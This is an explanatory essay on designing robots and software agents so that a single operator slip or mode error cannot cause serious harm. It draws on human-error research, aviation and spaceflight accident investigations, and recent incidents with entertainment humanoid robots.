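# Designing AI so that a single operator mistake cannot trigger a dangerous mode

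## What does it mean for one mistake to set off a dangerous mode?

A mode is a state of a system that determines what it does and how it interprets the next command. The same key can type a letter in one mode of a text editor and delete a line in another, and the same button on a remote control can make a robot wave or kick, depending on the routine someone has selected. Modes let a few controls do many things, but they also let a small human error have a large effect. The operator (whoever gives the system commands or settings by button, speech, text or configuration) can lose track of the mode, press the neighbouring button or give a valid command in the wrong place. Psychologists and engineers have studied such errors in cockpits and text editors for decades. These errors now also matter for robots that run on learned policies (programs trained on data instead of written by hand) and for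 software agents, which use a language model to carry out tasks on a computer.

In a minor example, a humanoid robot was dancing for customers at a Haidilao hot-pot restaurant in Cupertino, California, when it knocked dishes and chopsticks off a table. A video that spread in March 2026 shows it still swinging its arms as three employees struggle to restrain it. The damage was a few spilled sauces. *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware at Haidilao* (Ngo, 2026) dates the incident to a few weeks before the video spread and relays an employee's account from the Mercury News that someone accidentally activated a more vigorous dance mode during the robot's normal greeting and dance. The Daily Beast's *Restaurant Staff Struggle to Restrain Dancing Robot Causing Dining Room Chaos* quotes the employee as saying that someone had "pressed the 'crazy dance' in a tight space".

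Haidilao gave NBC News a different explanation. eWeek's *Dancing Robot Goes Haywire at California Restaurant, Sends Plates and Food Flying* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the robot "was not malfunctioning or out of control". Its movements were preprogrammed, a guest had asked for it to come closer to a dining table than usual, and the limited space affected its movement. The quoted parts of the statement do not mention a wrong button.

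The two accounts agree that the robot did what somebody had told it to do and had too little room to do it. They differ over which human act was the error. In one, someone wanted a gentle dance and started a wild one by mistake. In the other, someone started the dance they wanted after putting the robot where no dance was safe. The employee's phrase fits both accounts, and the words "accidentally" and "wrong button" come from the reporters. The difference matters to a designer because a better laid-out remote control would help with a wrong press but not with a badly placed robot. A robot that could not start a vigorous routine with a table within reach of its arms would have prevented the accident in either case.

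On 1 June 2026, a humanoid robot, probably a G1 made by the Chinese company Unitree, kicked a boy in the abdomen at an amusement venue in Xinjiang while performing martial-arts moves near children without clear barriers. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536*, the fullest neutral record, adds that his mother said he was not seriously harmed and that the exact cause remains unknown. A sub-heading in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) says that, according to engineers, the robot was functioning "as intended", but the article neither names nor quotes any, so I would give the claim no weight.

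The boy's parents said that staff were operating the robot and that it was not autonomous, according to *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet RT en Español. If the parents are right, an operator started the kick or steered the robot into range. Nobody has shown whether that person pressed the wrong button or misjudged the distance.

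An earlier injury, which the Chinese press reported in August 2026, has a clearer link to an operator. On 12 November 2025 a kindergarten group visited the science museum in Xiangyang, Hubei province. The mother of one five-year-old girl later watched the surveillance footage and described it in 紫牛新闻's *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落* (2026). She said the children were standing around the robot when it approached under staff control, took two steps forward and spun with one leg raised. The foot hit her daughter in the mouth, and the girl lost four teeth, two of them during later treatment. A museum official said that the operator had failed to judge the safe distance and had operated the robot wrongly. The mother replied that there had been no barrier, cordon or person on watch, and that no one had given the family the operator's training records or the robot's operating log. Without the log,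 "operated wrongly" is as ambiguous as the "crazy dance" remark, because it could mean that the operator pressed the wrong button or pressed the right one at the wrong distance.

A designer also can't count on a trained operator. 中国新闻周刊's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026) quotes Huang Nan, who runs operations at an amusement park with several such robots. Huang said that a person with no experience can very easily learn to operate one by remote control, that the industry has no common standard, and that the usual precautions (a stage, a cordon, a person on watch) depend entirely on the goodwill of the show's organizer.

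### Slips, mistakes of intention and mode errors

Much of the vocabulary for classifying these errors comes from the psychologist Donald Norman. *Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981) examined roughly 1,000 incidents, 200 of them from his own collection, and defined a slip as performing an action one did not intend. His 1983 paper, *Design rules based on analyses of human error*, describes a slip as meaning to do the right thing but getting a different result. For example, someone might mean to put the lid on the sugar bowl but put it on the coffee cup.

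Norman set aside errors in choosing goals, making decisions and solving problems. Psychologists usually call these mistakes, as distinct from slips, but everyday speech calls both mistakes, so "mistake of intention" is a clearer term. The person does what they intended to do, but should not have intended it. For example, an operator might decide that a spinning kick would amuse a ring of small children, and press the correct button to start one.

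A mode error is an action that would be right in the mode the person believes is active but is wrong in the mode that is active. Norman's main example is a text editor with one mode for entering text and another for giving commands. In one experimental editor, a user who tried to insert the word "edit" while the system was in command mode destroyed the entire manuscript and then the means of undoing the damage. Norman counted mode errors as slips, although the person forms a sensible intention and carries it out properly. In his words, "the fault lies in specification of the situation". He also applied the idea beyond machines with labelled modes, for example to a man who reached up to take off his glasses when he was not wearing any. An operator who starts a dance in the belief that the floor is clear makes the same kind of error, but misjudges the room rather than the machine.

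Norman classified slips by their mental source. Some arise when a person forms an intention. Others arise when a habit takes over, as when he meant to drive to the fish store but drove home instead, or when an action is triggered at the wrong moment. This classification is relevant to why competent people command the wrong mode, but it is less useful for designing a machine, because many of these slips reach the machine as valid commands that the operator did not mean. Norman argued that catching a slip requires a mechanism that compares what someone expected with what occurred. The machine has no direct record of what the operator expected, so a designer needs a classification based on the command, the machine's state and its sensor readings.

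### Five routes to harm

Sorted by what is wrong with the command, or with the state in which it arrives, there are five routes from an operator's error to harm:

- The wrong command: an operator reaching for "wave" presses "kick", the button beside it.
- The right command in the wrong mode: an operator pushes the joystick to turn a robot's head while the joystick controls its legs.
- The right command in the wrong place: staff start the usual dance with a laid table within reach of the robot's arms.
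- A mode that changed by itself: a robot loses its radio link and switches from remote control to autonomous walking, and the operator's next tap on "forward" sends it across the room instead of one step.
- A setting left on from earlier: a technician turns off obstacle detection for an evening test, and the morning shift gives an ordinary command to walk.

Apart from the dance, which follows Haidilao's version of events, these examples are hypothetical.

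A mode that changed by itself and a setting left on from earlier can both lead the operator into a mode error. They deserve separate entries because what the operator knows differs in each case. Someone who changed the mode a moment ago at least had the information and lost it. When the machine made the change, the operator depends on whatever signal it gave. When a colleague left a setting on overnight, the operator may never have had a reason to look. The categories are not sharply divided, as Norman also found. He listed the driver who engages the starter of a running engine under repeated steps, but remarked that it could equally be a mode error.

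Routes also combine. By the employee's account, the mess in Cupertino required both a wrong command and a wrong place. In an empty hall, the "crazy dance" would have startled people but broken nothing. If the museum's explanation is right, distance was the deciding factor in the Xiangyang kick. Whether a mode is dangerous depends on the surroundings in which it runs. A spinning kick can be safe on a fenced stage, while even a slow walk is dangerous at the top of a staircase. A list of forbidden modes would therefore be a poor definition of danger, because a designer who labels modes "safe" and "unsafe" in advance will mislabel some of each.

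### The design goal

The goal is to design the AI so that no single operator action, at any moment, is enough to cause serious harm.

The goal covers slips, mode errors and mistakes of intention alike, because it does not mention the operator's state of mind. *Design rules based on analyses of human error* aims to reduce both the occurrence of error and its effects. The goal here concerns only the effects, so a system could meet it even if its operators made errors every day.

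A mistake is "enough" if no further act or failure is needed. If a routine ends harmlessly only when somebody reaches the stop control in time, the press that started it was enough, and the design fails. "Serious" needs a threshold, and any sensible one would exclude spilled sauce and include a child losing teeth. The test has to be what the action could do, not what it happened to do. According to Ngo, the three employees in Cupertino had to duck repeatedly to avoid the robot's arms. The same press might have injured a diner whose face was in the way.

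The most demanding part of the goal is "at any moment." It means that for every state *s* that the machine and its surroundings can reach, and every action *a* open to the operator in *s*, taking *a* in *s* must not lead to serious harm unless something else then fails. If the morning shift gives a command that would have been harmless without last night's test setting, and it causes serious harm, the design still fails to meet the goal, because earlier errors are part of *s*.

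Taken strictly, the rule that a single operator mistake cannot trigger a dangerous mode forbids any series of operator actions that ends in harm, because just before the last action, one action is enough. A two-step procedure of "arm" and then "start" would break the rule as soon as someone armed the machine. The designer can meet the strict rule by also requiring a condition that operator actions can't satisfy, such as a sensor reading that shows nobody within reach. Or the designer can relax the rule and allow a state one step from harm, provided that the operator entered it on purpose and can see that it is active, and that it expires soon. The first option gives stronger protection, but it depends on the sensor and the test behind it. The second is cheaper, but the machine may stay armed after the need has passed, and a single mistake could then start it.

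The robot must also still do its job, since a robot that never moves would meet the goal. 中国新闻周刊 describes how Huang's park tries to meet both requirements. Its rules forbid large, fast movements while a robot interacts with children, and staff must clear people away before any large movement. The robot can therefore still kick during the show, but the protection depends on the same staff whose mistakes it is meant to guard against.

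The goal does not cover sabotage, intrusion, or a system that pursues its own ends. A saboteur will take the second action as readily as the first. An intruder who has taken control of a system may be able to switch off its checks as well as send it commands. A system that pursues its own ends can do damage without any operator error. Ordinary breakdowns are also a separate matter. The Online Citizen's *Humanoid robot kicks child during public performance in Xinjiang* (2026) mentions another G1 that reportedly lost its balance in front of a crowd earlier in the year, fell, and thrashed its limbs until it struck a man and made his nose bleed. The article gives no indication that an operator's mistake caused this.

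## Why do competent people command the wrong mode?

Degani, Kirlik and Shafto (1995), in *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, trace mode problems to three causes. An operator can misidentify the current mode, misunderstand how the machine behaves in it, or fail to predict what the next change of mode will bring. Someone can read the mode correctly off a display and still not know what that mode does, so a clearer display would help with the first cause but do little for the other two.

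Much of the evidence comes from text editors, where experimenters can count errors keystroke by keystroke, and from airliners, where recorders preserve what the crew did and said.

### Losing track of the mode

*The Prevention of Mode Errors Through Sensory Feedback* (Sellen, Kurtenbach and Buxton, 1992) compared two ways of reminding people which mode they were in. The experimenters simulated vi, a text editor with a reputation for mode errors. The keys h, j, k and l move the cursor in its navigation mode but type letters in its insert mode. Twelve expert vi users and twelve people who had never used it worked through blocks of about 190 words, typing "errorerror" after each of the 75 words in capitals. That string contains none of the navigation letters, so the experimenters could tell an attempt to type from an attempt to move. To make people lose their place, a second computer interrupted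 them every few seconds with a digit and a beep, and the beeps came faster until the participant clicked the matching button.

Each participant worked under four conditions. In two, they entered insert mode by pressing i and left it by pressing escape. In the other two, they held down a foot pedal while inserting text. Within each pair, one condition gave no visual sign of the mode, and the other turned the whole screen dark pink during insertion.

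Both the pedal and the pink screen reduced mode errors, but the pedal had the larger effect. The choice between pedal and keyboard accounted for 11.0 to 15.6 per cent of the variance in errors, depending on whether an unnecessary press of escape counted as an error, and the screen colour accounted for 4.1 to 4.8 per cent. Sellen and colleagues caution that this comparison depends on how strong the experimenter makes each signal, and that a flashing screen might have done better. The pedal also helped people resume editing sooner after an interruption, which suggests they spent less time working out where they were. The colour made no significant difference to that delay, and it did not further reduce errors among experts who had the pedal.

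Expert vi users made more mode errors on average than novices, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance. This is probably because experts recover so quickly that an error matters little to them. Many experts also habitually pressed escape an extra time to make sure of the mode. The habit is harmless in vi, where the extra press only produces a beep, but it would leave the operator in the wrong mode on any machine where a second press switches the mode back.

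Unlike the pink screen, the pedal required continuous effort, did not compete for visual attention, and used the foot, which had no other work to do. A second experiment, with fifteen vi experts and no pink screen, added a latching pedal that switched insert mode on with one press and off with another. People made significantly fewer errors with the pedal they had to hold than with the latching pedal or the keyboard, so using the foot does not by itself explain the original pedal's advantage. When extra presses of escape were not counted as errors, the latching pedal was no better than the keyboard.

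Sellen and colleagues conclude that people lose track of a mode less often when they maintain it themselves than when the system maintains it for them. Their results show that using the foot does not in itself explain the difference. The results do not show whether the effort or the continuous sensation that accompanies it is responsible, and they suggest testing this with a device that presses on the user's arm while a mode is active.

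For a robot, the equivalent would be a button that the operator must hold down for a vigorous routine to continue. If the operator's attention wanders and their hand relaxes, the mode ends. Sellen and colleagues recommend this method for modes that people need often but briefly, because holding a button down for long is tiring. The method doesn't help an operator who has picked the wrong button and is holding it down.

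Even a display that states the mode can be easy to misread. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe an airliner in which pilots enter either a vertical speed or a flight path angle through the same display. Depending on the active mode, nearly the same digits command a descent at 2,500 feet per minute or at an angle of 2.5 degrees. At a ground speed of 140 knots, which is typical for an approach, 2.5 degrees is about 620 feet per minute. A pilot who intends to set the angle but is in vertical speed mode therefore descends about four times as fast as intended, after entering what looks like the right number.

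Sarter and Woods name the crash of an airliner on Mont Sainte-Odile, near Strasbourg, on 20 January 1992 as an example of the accidents to which a proliferation of modes can contribute. They describe this display separately and do not say that it caused the crash, although people often use it to explain what happened. The display is good evidence of a trap in the design, but it does not establish what the crew believed they had selected.

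### Finding an ambiguous mode on paper

Designers can find some of these traps without an accident or even an experiment. *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) shows this with a car's cruise control and an incident that happened when Degani was driving.

On a rainy night, a driver in traffic moving at about 40 miles per hour set his cruise control to that speed. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the gas pedal and drove at 60 for about ten miles. By his exit he had forgotten about the cruise control, and nothing in the car indicated that it was engaged. He took his foot off the pedal, expecting the car to coast down the ramp and slow for the bend at the end. Just below 40 miles per hour, the cruise control took over with a jolt, and he lost control of the car as it entered an intersection, which happened to be empty.

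Andre and Degani divide the system into five levels, each combining what the machine is doing with what the driver is doing. The last two columns below follow from their description.

| Level | State of the cruise control | Who controls the speed | Switch | What happens with no foot on a pedal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Driver | Off | The car slows down |
| 2 | On, no speed set | Driver | On | The car slows down |
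| 3 | On, speed stored, disengaged by the brake | Driver | On | The car slows down |
| 4 | Engaged, but the driver is overriding it with the gas pedal | Driver | On | The car slows to the stored speed, then the machine holds it there |
| 5 | Engaged and active | Machine | On | The machine holds the stored speed |

The driver takes the car from level 2 to level 5 by setting a speed, to level 4 by pressing the gas pedal, and to level 3 by braking. Only the return from level 4 to level 5 happens without the driver acting at that moment, when the car slows to the stored speed.

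In both level 2 and level 4, the driver controls the speed with the gas pedal and the switch is in the same position, but lifting the foot has a different result in each. This is a fault because even a driver who knows the system perfectly cannot tell which result to expect unless he remembers what he did ten miles earlier.

The comparison can be turned into a general test. Let *o*(*s*) stand for everything the operator can perceive about the machine in state *s*, and *T*(*s*, *a*) for what follows when the operator takes action *a* in that state. The design contains a trap if there are two states *s* and *s*′ and an action *a* such that

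*o*(*s*) = *o*(*s*′), but *T*(*s*, *a*) and *T*(*s*′, *a*) differ in a way that matters for safety.

To apply the condition, a designer lists the states, groups those that look alike, and compares the results of each action within each group. Where the results differ, the designer can either make the states look different or make the results the same. A lamp that lights whenever the cruise control is engaged would make *o* differ between levels 2 and 4. Cancelling the stored speed after a minute of driving above it would make *T* the same. The second fix is stronger because it doesn't depend on the driver looking at a lamp.

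In their test, Andre and Degani deliberately assume that the operator remembers nothing and must be able to work out from the display what the machine will do next. Many drivers would remember setting a speed, but a design that relies on that memory will fail with tired drivers.

Larger machines have many more possible states. Degani and colleagues describe the status of a complex system as a vector of the active modes of all its parts, so a machine with ten independent on-off settings has 1,024 possible combinations. A computer can compare them all if someone has described each setting and what the operator sees.

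The diagram also leaves out the beliefs an operator might form from poor feedback. *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion* (Bishop, Harrington and colleagues, 2023) adapts a hazard analysis method to that problem. The method treats people, software and organizations as interacting parts of one system. Analysts examine the model of the process that each human or automatic controller acts on, look for feedback that could make the model wrong, and write requirements to prevent this. The paper demonstrates the approach on the Boeing 777 autopilot. *The use of System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) on Novel Tiltrotor Aircraft* (Basnight, 2024) applies the method to aircraft whose rotors tilt between vertical and forward flight. Neither paper measures how many mode errors the resulting requirements prevent.

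### Knowing the mode but not what it does

Airline pilots train for years and their displays name the active modes, so studying them is a hard test of whether knowledge and labels are enough to prevent mode errors. Sarter and Woods studied how pilots use the flight management system, a set of computers that can fly a programmed route from takeoff to landing. They asked twenty airline pilots to fly a simulated Boeing 737-300 from Los Angeles to San Francisco, which took about an hour. Fourteen had flown the type in service, with an average of about 1,000 hours in computerized cockpits, and six were finishing their training on it. The researchers built the flight around situations that earlier surveys and observations had shown to cause pilots trouble, and asked questions during its quiet phases.

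Routine work went well. Fewer than six of the twenty had difficulty with tasks such as changing a route or setting up a holding pattern. The trouble came with unusual situations:

- Asked how they would abandon a takeoff at 40 knots, sixteen pilots said they would pull the throttles back, reverse the engines and brake. They left out disconnecting the autothrottle, which at that speed would push the throttles forward again. Four pilots gave the right answer, and one of those did not know the reason for it.
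- Asked how to leave the automatic approach mode once the aircraft had locked on to the landing path, only three pilots could name all three methods, and seven knew none. Six believed that pressing the approach button again would work, which it would not.
- When the researchers cut the radio signal that guides the descent, some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking at the display from which the indications had vanished.

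The takeoff result needs some care because the pilots only described what they would do. Some argued afterwards that they could have held the throttles back by hand, but Sarter and Woods doubt that a pilot who did not expect the throttles to move would have been ready to hold them.

In the discussion after the flight, 15 per cent of the pilots could explain what the autothrottle does during a takeoff, but they had failed to apply this knowledge when asked to abandon one. Others had not realised that their knowledge was incomplete, and one remarked, "I never knew that I did not know this." A pilot can fly for years without discovering such a gap, because a few familiar modes are enough for ordinary flights. This is one reason that an operator's confidence or clean record is a poor guide to how that person will manage an unfamiliar mode.

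The crash at Nagoya shows how such a gap can turn a small slip into a disaster. According to the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996), the first officer of a China Airlines Airbus A300-600R was flying the approach by hand on 26 April 1994 when, at about 1,070 feet, he triggered the "go" lever. This lever puts the aircraft into go-around mode, which is used to abandon a landing and climb away. It sits below the knob of the thrust lever, and pilots operate it with the same finger movement they use to grip the knob. The Commission could not establish whether he mistook it for the autothrottle disconnect button or caught it while adjusting the thrust.

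The crew did well on Degani's first cause, because they identified the mode almost at once. Within about five seconds, the captain told the first officer that he had triggered the lever. The captain then told him to disengage it and pointed out twice more that the aircraft was in go-around mode.

The crew did not know how to leave the mode. They had to select both a new lateral mode and a new vertical mode, and the landing mode button could select neither. The Commission infers that they used only that button. Thirteen seconds after the slip, one of them engaged both autopilots, perhaps hoping they would bring the aircraft back to the landing path. The autopilots also went into go-around mode and began to raise the nose.

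Meanwhile, the first officer was pushing the control wheel forward to descend, as the captain had told him to. This moved the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail. The autopilot responded by tilting the whole horizontal stabilizer the other way, and within about 18 seconds the stabilizer was nearly at its limit. The stabilizer has about three times the area of the elevators, so its effect was bound to overpower theirs. The switch pilots normally use to adjust the stabilizer had no effect while an autopilot was engaged.

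The first officer then disconnected the autopilots, but the stabilizer stayed where it was. As the aircraft slowed, an automatic protection against stalling increased the thrust, which pitched the nose up further. The captain took over, soon decided to abandon the landing after all, and added more thrust. The aircraft climbed steeply, stalled and crashed 100 seconds after the slip. The crash killed 264 of the 271 people on board.

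Pressing the lever put the aircraft into a state in which two ordinary actions, engaging an autopilot and pushing the nose down, worked against each other. The press alone was not enough to cause the crash. The captain's repeated order to push makes sense under any of the beliefs the Commission considers possible. He may not have known the autopilots were on, or he may have thought the first officer had left go-around mode. He may also have believed, perhaps from his experience with the Boeing 747, that a pilot could overpower the autopilot by hand.

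Similar conflicts between crew and autopilot had occurred in 1985, 1989 and 1991. In June 1993 Airbus recommended a modification that would disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode, above 400 feet, when a pilot pushed or pulled the wheel with more than 15 kilograms of force. China Airlines planned to install it the next time a flight control computer went for repair, but none went for repair before the accident. The Commission believes the modification would have prevented the stabilizer's abnormal position. It would have worked even if the crew understood the mode no better, because it responded to the pilot's force on the wheel.

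Training had not prevented the mistake. The checklist for the first officer's simulator course included a demonstration of misusing the autopilot in go-around mode, and the item was ticked. The captain's checklist did not include it. The aircraft's manual warned pilots against overriding the autopilot but also presented the override as protection against a faulty autopilot. In its recommendations, the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission accepts that routine training can only partly prepare a crew for an emergency, when stress limits their ability to think, and asks for a design review that takes this into account.

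### Modes that change by themselves

A person started the chain of events at Nagoya, but advanced automation can also change mode without a command, for example when an aircraft reaches a target altitude or nears a speed limit. Sarter and Woods had earlier surveyed the Boeing 737-300 pilots of one airline, and 28 of the problem reports they received concerned such changes. Most often, a pilot had set a rate of climb or descent that took the aircraft outside its permitted speed range, so the system switched to another mode to protect the speed, and the rate changed sharply. Only 135 of the airline's 887 pilots replied, so the survey shows what kinds of surprise occur but not how common they are.

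When a machine changes mode only on command, an operator who loses track of the mode causes harm only by taking a wrong action, which Sarter and Woods call an error of commission. Once the machine can change mode and carry out long sequences by itself, the operator can also cause harm through an error of omission, by not stepping in because they see no reason to. Checks on incoming commands cannot catch an omission, because no command arrives.

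A command can also change the mode as an unexpected side effect. Sarter and Woods cite the 1990 crash at Bangalore, where an airliner entered "open descent", a mode in which the engines idle and altitude limits the crew programmed earlier do not apply. One of the three ways to enter this mode was to select a lower altitude while the aircraft was settling at the previous one, which at Bangalore meant within 200 feet of it. Outside that phase, the same selection would not have changed the mode. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did not realize how close the aircraft was to the previous altitude, and so had no reason to check the mode display. The crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact.

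According to Woods and Sarter's *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (1998), automation surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, its users have gaps in their understanding of it, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. Flight crews usually notice the problem from the aircraft's movement rather than the mode display, and by then they may have little room to recover. A robot's operator would be in a similar position if the first sign of a changed mode were a moving arm.

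Woods and Sarter also report that, when faced with evidence of these problems, some designers said the system had performed as designed and others blamed erratic human behaviour. Both replies can be partly accurate, as at Nagoya, where the A300's automatic controls worked as designed and the crew did make errors. But several earlier crews had run into the same type of conflict, so individual erratic behaviour is a poor explanation.

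### Commands in ordinary language

None of these studies involved a system that takes commands in ordinary language, so applying their findings to one requires inference. Degani and colleagues assume that a machine is always in one mode or another. A language-controlled robot or software agent fits that assumption poorly, because its behaviour can depend on the wording of a request and on everything said before it, and no designer can list all the possibilities.

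The problem of hidden state carries over most directly. "Do that again, but faster" means something different if a colleague has changed the routine since the speaker last looked. Some of the hidden state is still a short list of settings, such as the speed limit, whether obstacle detection is on, and whether an agent is connected to a test system or a live one. A designer can apply the cruise control test to these. If the same instruction would be harmless under one setting and dangerous under another, and the operator cannot see which is active, the design has the same fault as Degani's car.

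Interruptions probably matter as much as they did in the text-editing task, particularly for someone who supervises several agents and returns to each after a gap. Holding down a pedal could suit a robot's brief, vigorous movement, but it is less promising for agents because no one can do it for the hours an agent works. At most, an operator might hold a control during the few steps that need a dangerous permission.

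Ordinary language may also make operators more likely to assume that a system understands what they leave unsaid. In the simulator, five of the six pilots in training and two of the fourteen experienced pilots at least once entered a new target but forgot to activate a mode that would pursue it. Sarter and Woods suggest that they were treating the system like a human colleague, who would have understood that a new target is meant to be followed. Operators are far more likely to make this assumption about a system that replies in fluent sentences than about a cockpit keypad. Such a system may also guess what the operator left unsaid and act on a wrong guess, whereas the cockpit system took no action.

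The second of Degani's causes, not grasping what a mode does, is harder to remedy when the machine runs on a learned policy. The pilots had a manual, however unclear, and engineers who could state exactly when go-around mode would end. For a learned policy, nobody can write out a complete rule that connects each instruction to the resulting movement. Operators can still learn about the settings that someone has listed through training and better displays. For the rest, protection has to come from measures that work even when the operator has misunderstood the machine, as the force-sensitive disconnect would have done at Nagoya.

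## How do engineers keep one human error from causing a catastrophe?

At Nagoya, the slip with the "go" lever became fatal only because of what the crew did next. On 31 October 2014, moving one handle was enough to destroy SpaceShipTwo, a rocket plane that Scaled Composites was testing for Virgin Galactic's planned tourist flights. The copilot moved the correct handle, but at least 13 seconds too soon. He died, and the pilot was seriously injured.

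### The SpaceShipTwo accident

SpaceShipTwo had a "feather", a tail section that could pivot upward by 60 degrees to slow and steady the craft as it fell back into the atmosphere. A lock handle opened the locks that held the feather down, and a separate feather handle worked the actuators that raised it.

If the locks jammed shut, the craft would have to re-enter with the feather down, which was dangerous from a great height. Scaled therefore had the copilot open the locks on the way up, at Mach 1.4 (1.4 times the speed of sound). If they stuck, the crew could still shut down the motor before Mach 1.8 and glide home. At Mach 1.4 the airflow pressed the tail down and helped keep the feather closed, but just below the speed of sound the airflow pushed the tail up with more force than the actuators could resist.

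The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the flight from cockpit video and telemetry. These times, in seconds after the carrier aircraft released SpaceShipTwo, follow from the record in the NTSB's *In-Flight Breakup During Test Flight* (2015):

- 2.5: The rocket motor starts.
- 7.8: The copilot calls out Mach 0.8, to prepare the pilot for a wobble near the speed of sound.
- 9.3: The copilot says "unlocking" and begins to move the lock handle. The display shows Mach 0.82.
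- 10.4: Both locks are open.
- 11.5: The feather starts to rise, although neither pilot has touched the feather handle.
- 13.0: The craft begins to break apart.

In later simulator tests, SpaceShipTwo took 23 to 26 seconds to reach Mach 1.4. The pilot did not know that the copilot had opened the locks early, and less than four seconds passed between the word "unlocking" and the breakup.

The copilot was an experienced test pilot who had completed 112 simulator runs in the preceding weeks. He had to perform three tasks from memory within seconds of each other, under vibration and acceleration that he had not felt for 18 months and that the simulator did not reproduce. Investigators considered whether he had mistaken a neighbouring figure on the display for the Mach number, but thought it unlikely. In Norman's terms, the error looks like a slip in which he performed a well-practised action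 at the wrong moment. The simulator did not model the feather rising by itself, so a pilot who unlocked it too soon during a training run would have seen nothing go wrong.

### What the hazard analysis left out

Scaled's engineers had recognised that a feather rising by itself during the climb would probably destroy the craft. They drew a fault tree, a diagram that traces which combinations of failures could cause it. They assumed the pilots would open the locks at the right time, because the pilots had trained for it. On that assumption, the feather could rise only if the left and right actuation systems both failed. The engineers calculated that the probability of this met their target of one in a million, and concluded the design needed no further protection.

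Let *q* be the chance that both actuation systems fail after a correct unlocking, and *p* the chance that the copilot unlocks too early. If an early unlocking always destroys the craft, the total risk per flight is

*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*.

Scaled had in effect set *p* to zero. With *q* at one in a million and *p* at one in a thousand, the total is about one in a thousand, a thousand times the target. This value of *p* is only an illustration, since nobody had measured it. A training record could not have shown that *p* was small enough. Even if the copilot had unlocked correctly in all 112 simulator runs, that record would be statistically compatible with an error rate of up to about 2.6 per cent.

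The federal guidance that Scaled used allows engineers to assume the crew will act correctly, but only on tasks that someone has evaluated and found reasonable. Scaled had tested this task in a simulator that lacked the vibration and acceleration of flight and had a lock handle that took less force to move than the real one. Its engineers programmed a caution message to appear if the feather was still locked at Mach 1.5, but provided nothing to stop or warn a pilot who unlocked it too soon. The programme manager told investigators that Scaled counted on the pilot "to do the right thing" and that adding redundancy was "complex".

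The Federal Aviation Administration, which issued the flight permit, required a hazard analysis that covered human error. In 2013 it determined that Scaled's analysis did not comply, and it waived the requirement even though Scaled had not asked it to. It did so without understanding whether the company's precautions would keep a single human error from causing a catastrophe.

### Who is to blame for a "human error"?

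The NTSB began its statement of probable cause for the SpaceShipTwo accident with Scaled's failure to protect against a single human error, which it said "set the stage for" the copilot's early unlocking. The emphasis was different in the headline of Spaceflight Now's report on the findings, *SpaceShipTwo mishap due to pilot error and company training oversight* (2015). The copilot's action was still part of the cause, but a designer should have expected it.

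The NTSB's ruling identifies causes. The board does not assign fault, and US law bars its reports from being used as evidence in civil actions for damages, but its reasoning still bears on blame. According to SpaceNews, board member Robert Sumwalt said nobody would accept a mechanical design in which one failed part could destroy the vehicle, and asked, "So why would a single point human failure be acceptable?" The board's chairman, Christopher Hart, added that even the best-trained person on their best day will make mistakes.

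Scaled was also better placed than the copilot to prevent the accident. Its engineers knew that unlocking the feather near the speed of sound could be catastrophic, but the pilots' handbook contained no warning about it. Investigators found only two written references that had reached the accident pilots, an email from 2010 and a slide from 2011. Both mentioned the loads on the tail, but not that unlocking the feather early could destroy the craft.

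Operators might take less care if designers answered for every lapse. This is a stronger reason to give operators more of the blame when someone else bears the harm, as when an operator with a remote control walks a robot towards a group of children. It is a weak reason in the case of SpaceShipTwo. The copilot departed from a procedure that he had practised and that the pilot had repeated aloud two minutes earlier, but his own life depended on getting it right, so the prospect of blame could hardly have made him more careful.

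Both the operator and the design can be to blame for an accident. At the Xiangyang science museum, the operator may have misjudged the distance, as the official said, and the museum may also have failed to provide a barrier, as the mother said. Whatever a court decides about fault, the mother's complaint is more useful to a designer, because a barrier would protect a child the next time an operator misjudges the distance.

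### NASA's requirement

NASA's technical standard for human-rating (NASA, 2023) requires space systems that carry people on NASA missions to withstand at least one inadvertent operator action without a catastrophic event. A human error analysis must verify that they do. Catastrophic events include the death or permanent disability of anyone on board. "Operator" covers everyone who commands the system or interacts with it during the mission, including staff in control centres.

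The next clause requires the design to tolerate an inadvertent action even when any single system failure is present, so a barrier that works only when nothing else has failed does not comply. NASA also doesn't let designers count emergency equipment, such as fire extinguishers and escape systems, towards the required failure tolerance, because it may not prevent the catastrophe it responds to.

The word "inadvertent" makes the rule's scope somewhat unclear. The SpaceShipTwo copilot moved the handle on purpose and announced it, so his action was arguably not inadvertent. But NASA's definition of human error includes performing a prescribed action out of sequence or at the wrong time, which covers what he did. The rule fits mistakes of intention least well, such as deciding that a spinning kick would amuse small children. Protecting against such mistakes requires a barrier that works regardless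 of what the operator intended.

### Barriers in order of strength

A barrier is anything meant to keep a human error from causing harm. Safety engineers rank barriers by reliability. The ranking the NTSB cites puts design changes first, followed by engineered safety devices, warning devices, and then training and procedures. Scaled had relied on training alone to prevent an early unlocking. The table gives a finer ranking for dangerous modes, with hypothetical robot examples.

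| Barrier, strongest first | SpaceShipTwo | Performing robot |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the mode | Keep the feather locked throughout the climb | Delete the spinning kick before a children's show |
| Limit its power | Fit actuators that can hold the feather down at any speed | Cap the speed and force of every limb |
| Interlock it | Block the lock handle near the speed of sound | Prevent large movements while sensors detect anyone within reach |
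| Require arming, then firing | Use separate "arm" and "fire" switches for the rocket motor | Use one control to enable vigorous routines and another to start one |
| Require a second person | Have the pilot confirm the speed before the copilot unlocks | Have an attendant on the floor press a second button |
| Warn | Display "wait to unlock" until Mach 1.4 | Sound a tone before any large movement |

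The order reflects how much each barrier depends on people doing the right thing at the time. Deleting a routine protects the audience even if all the staff are distracted, while a warning tone helps only if somebody hears it, understands it and has time to move. The ranking is a rule of thumb, and a well-built interlock can be better than a speed limit set too high.

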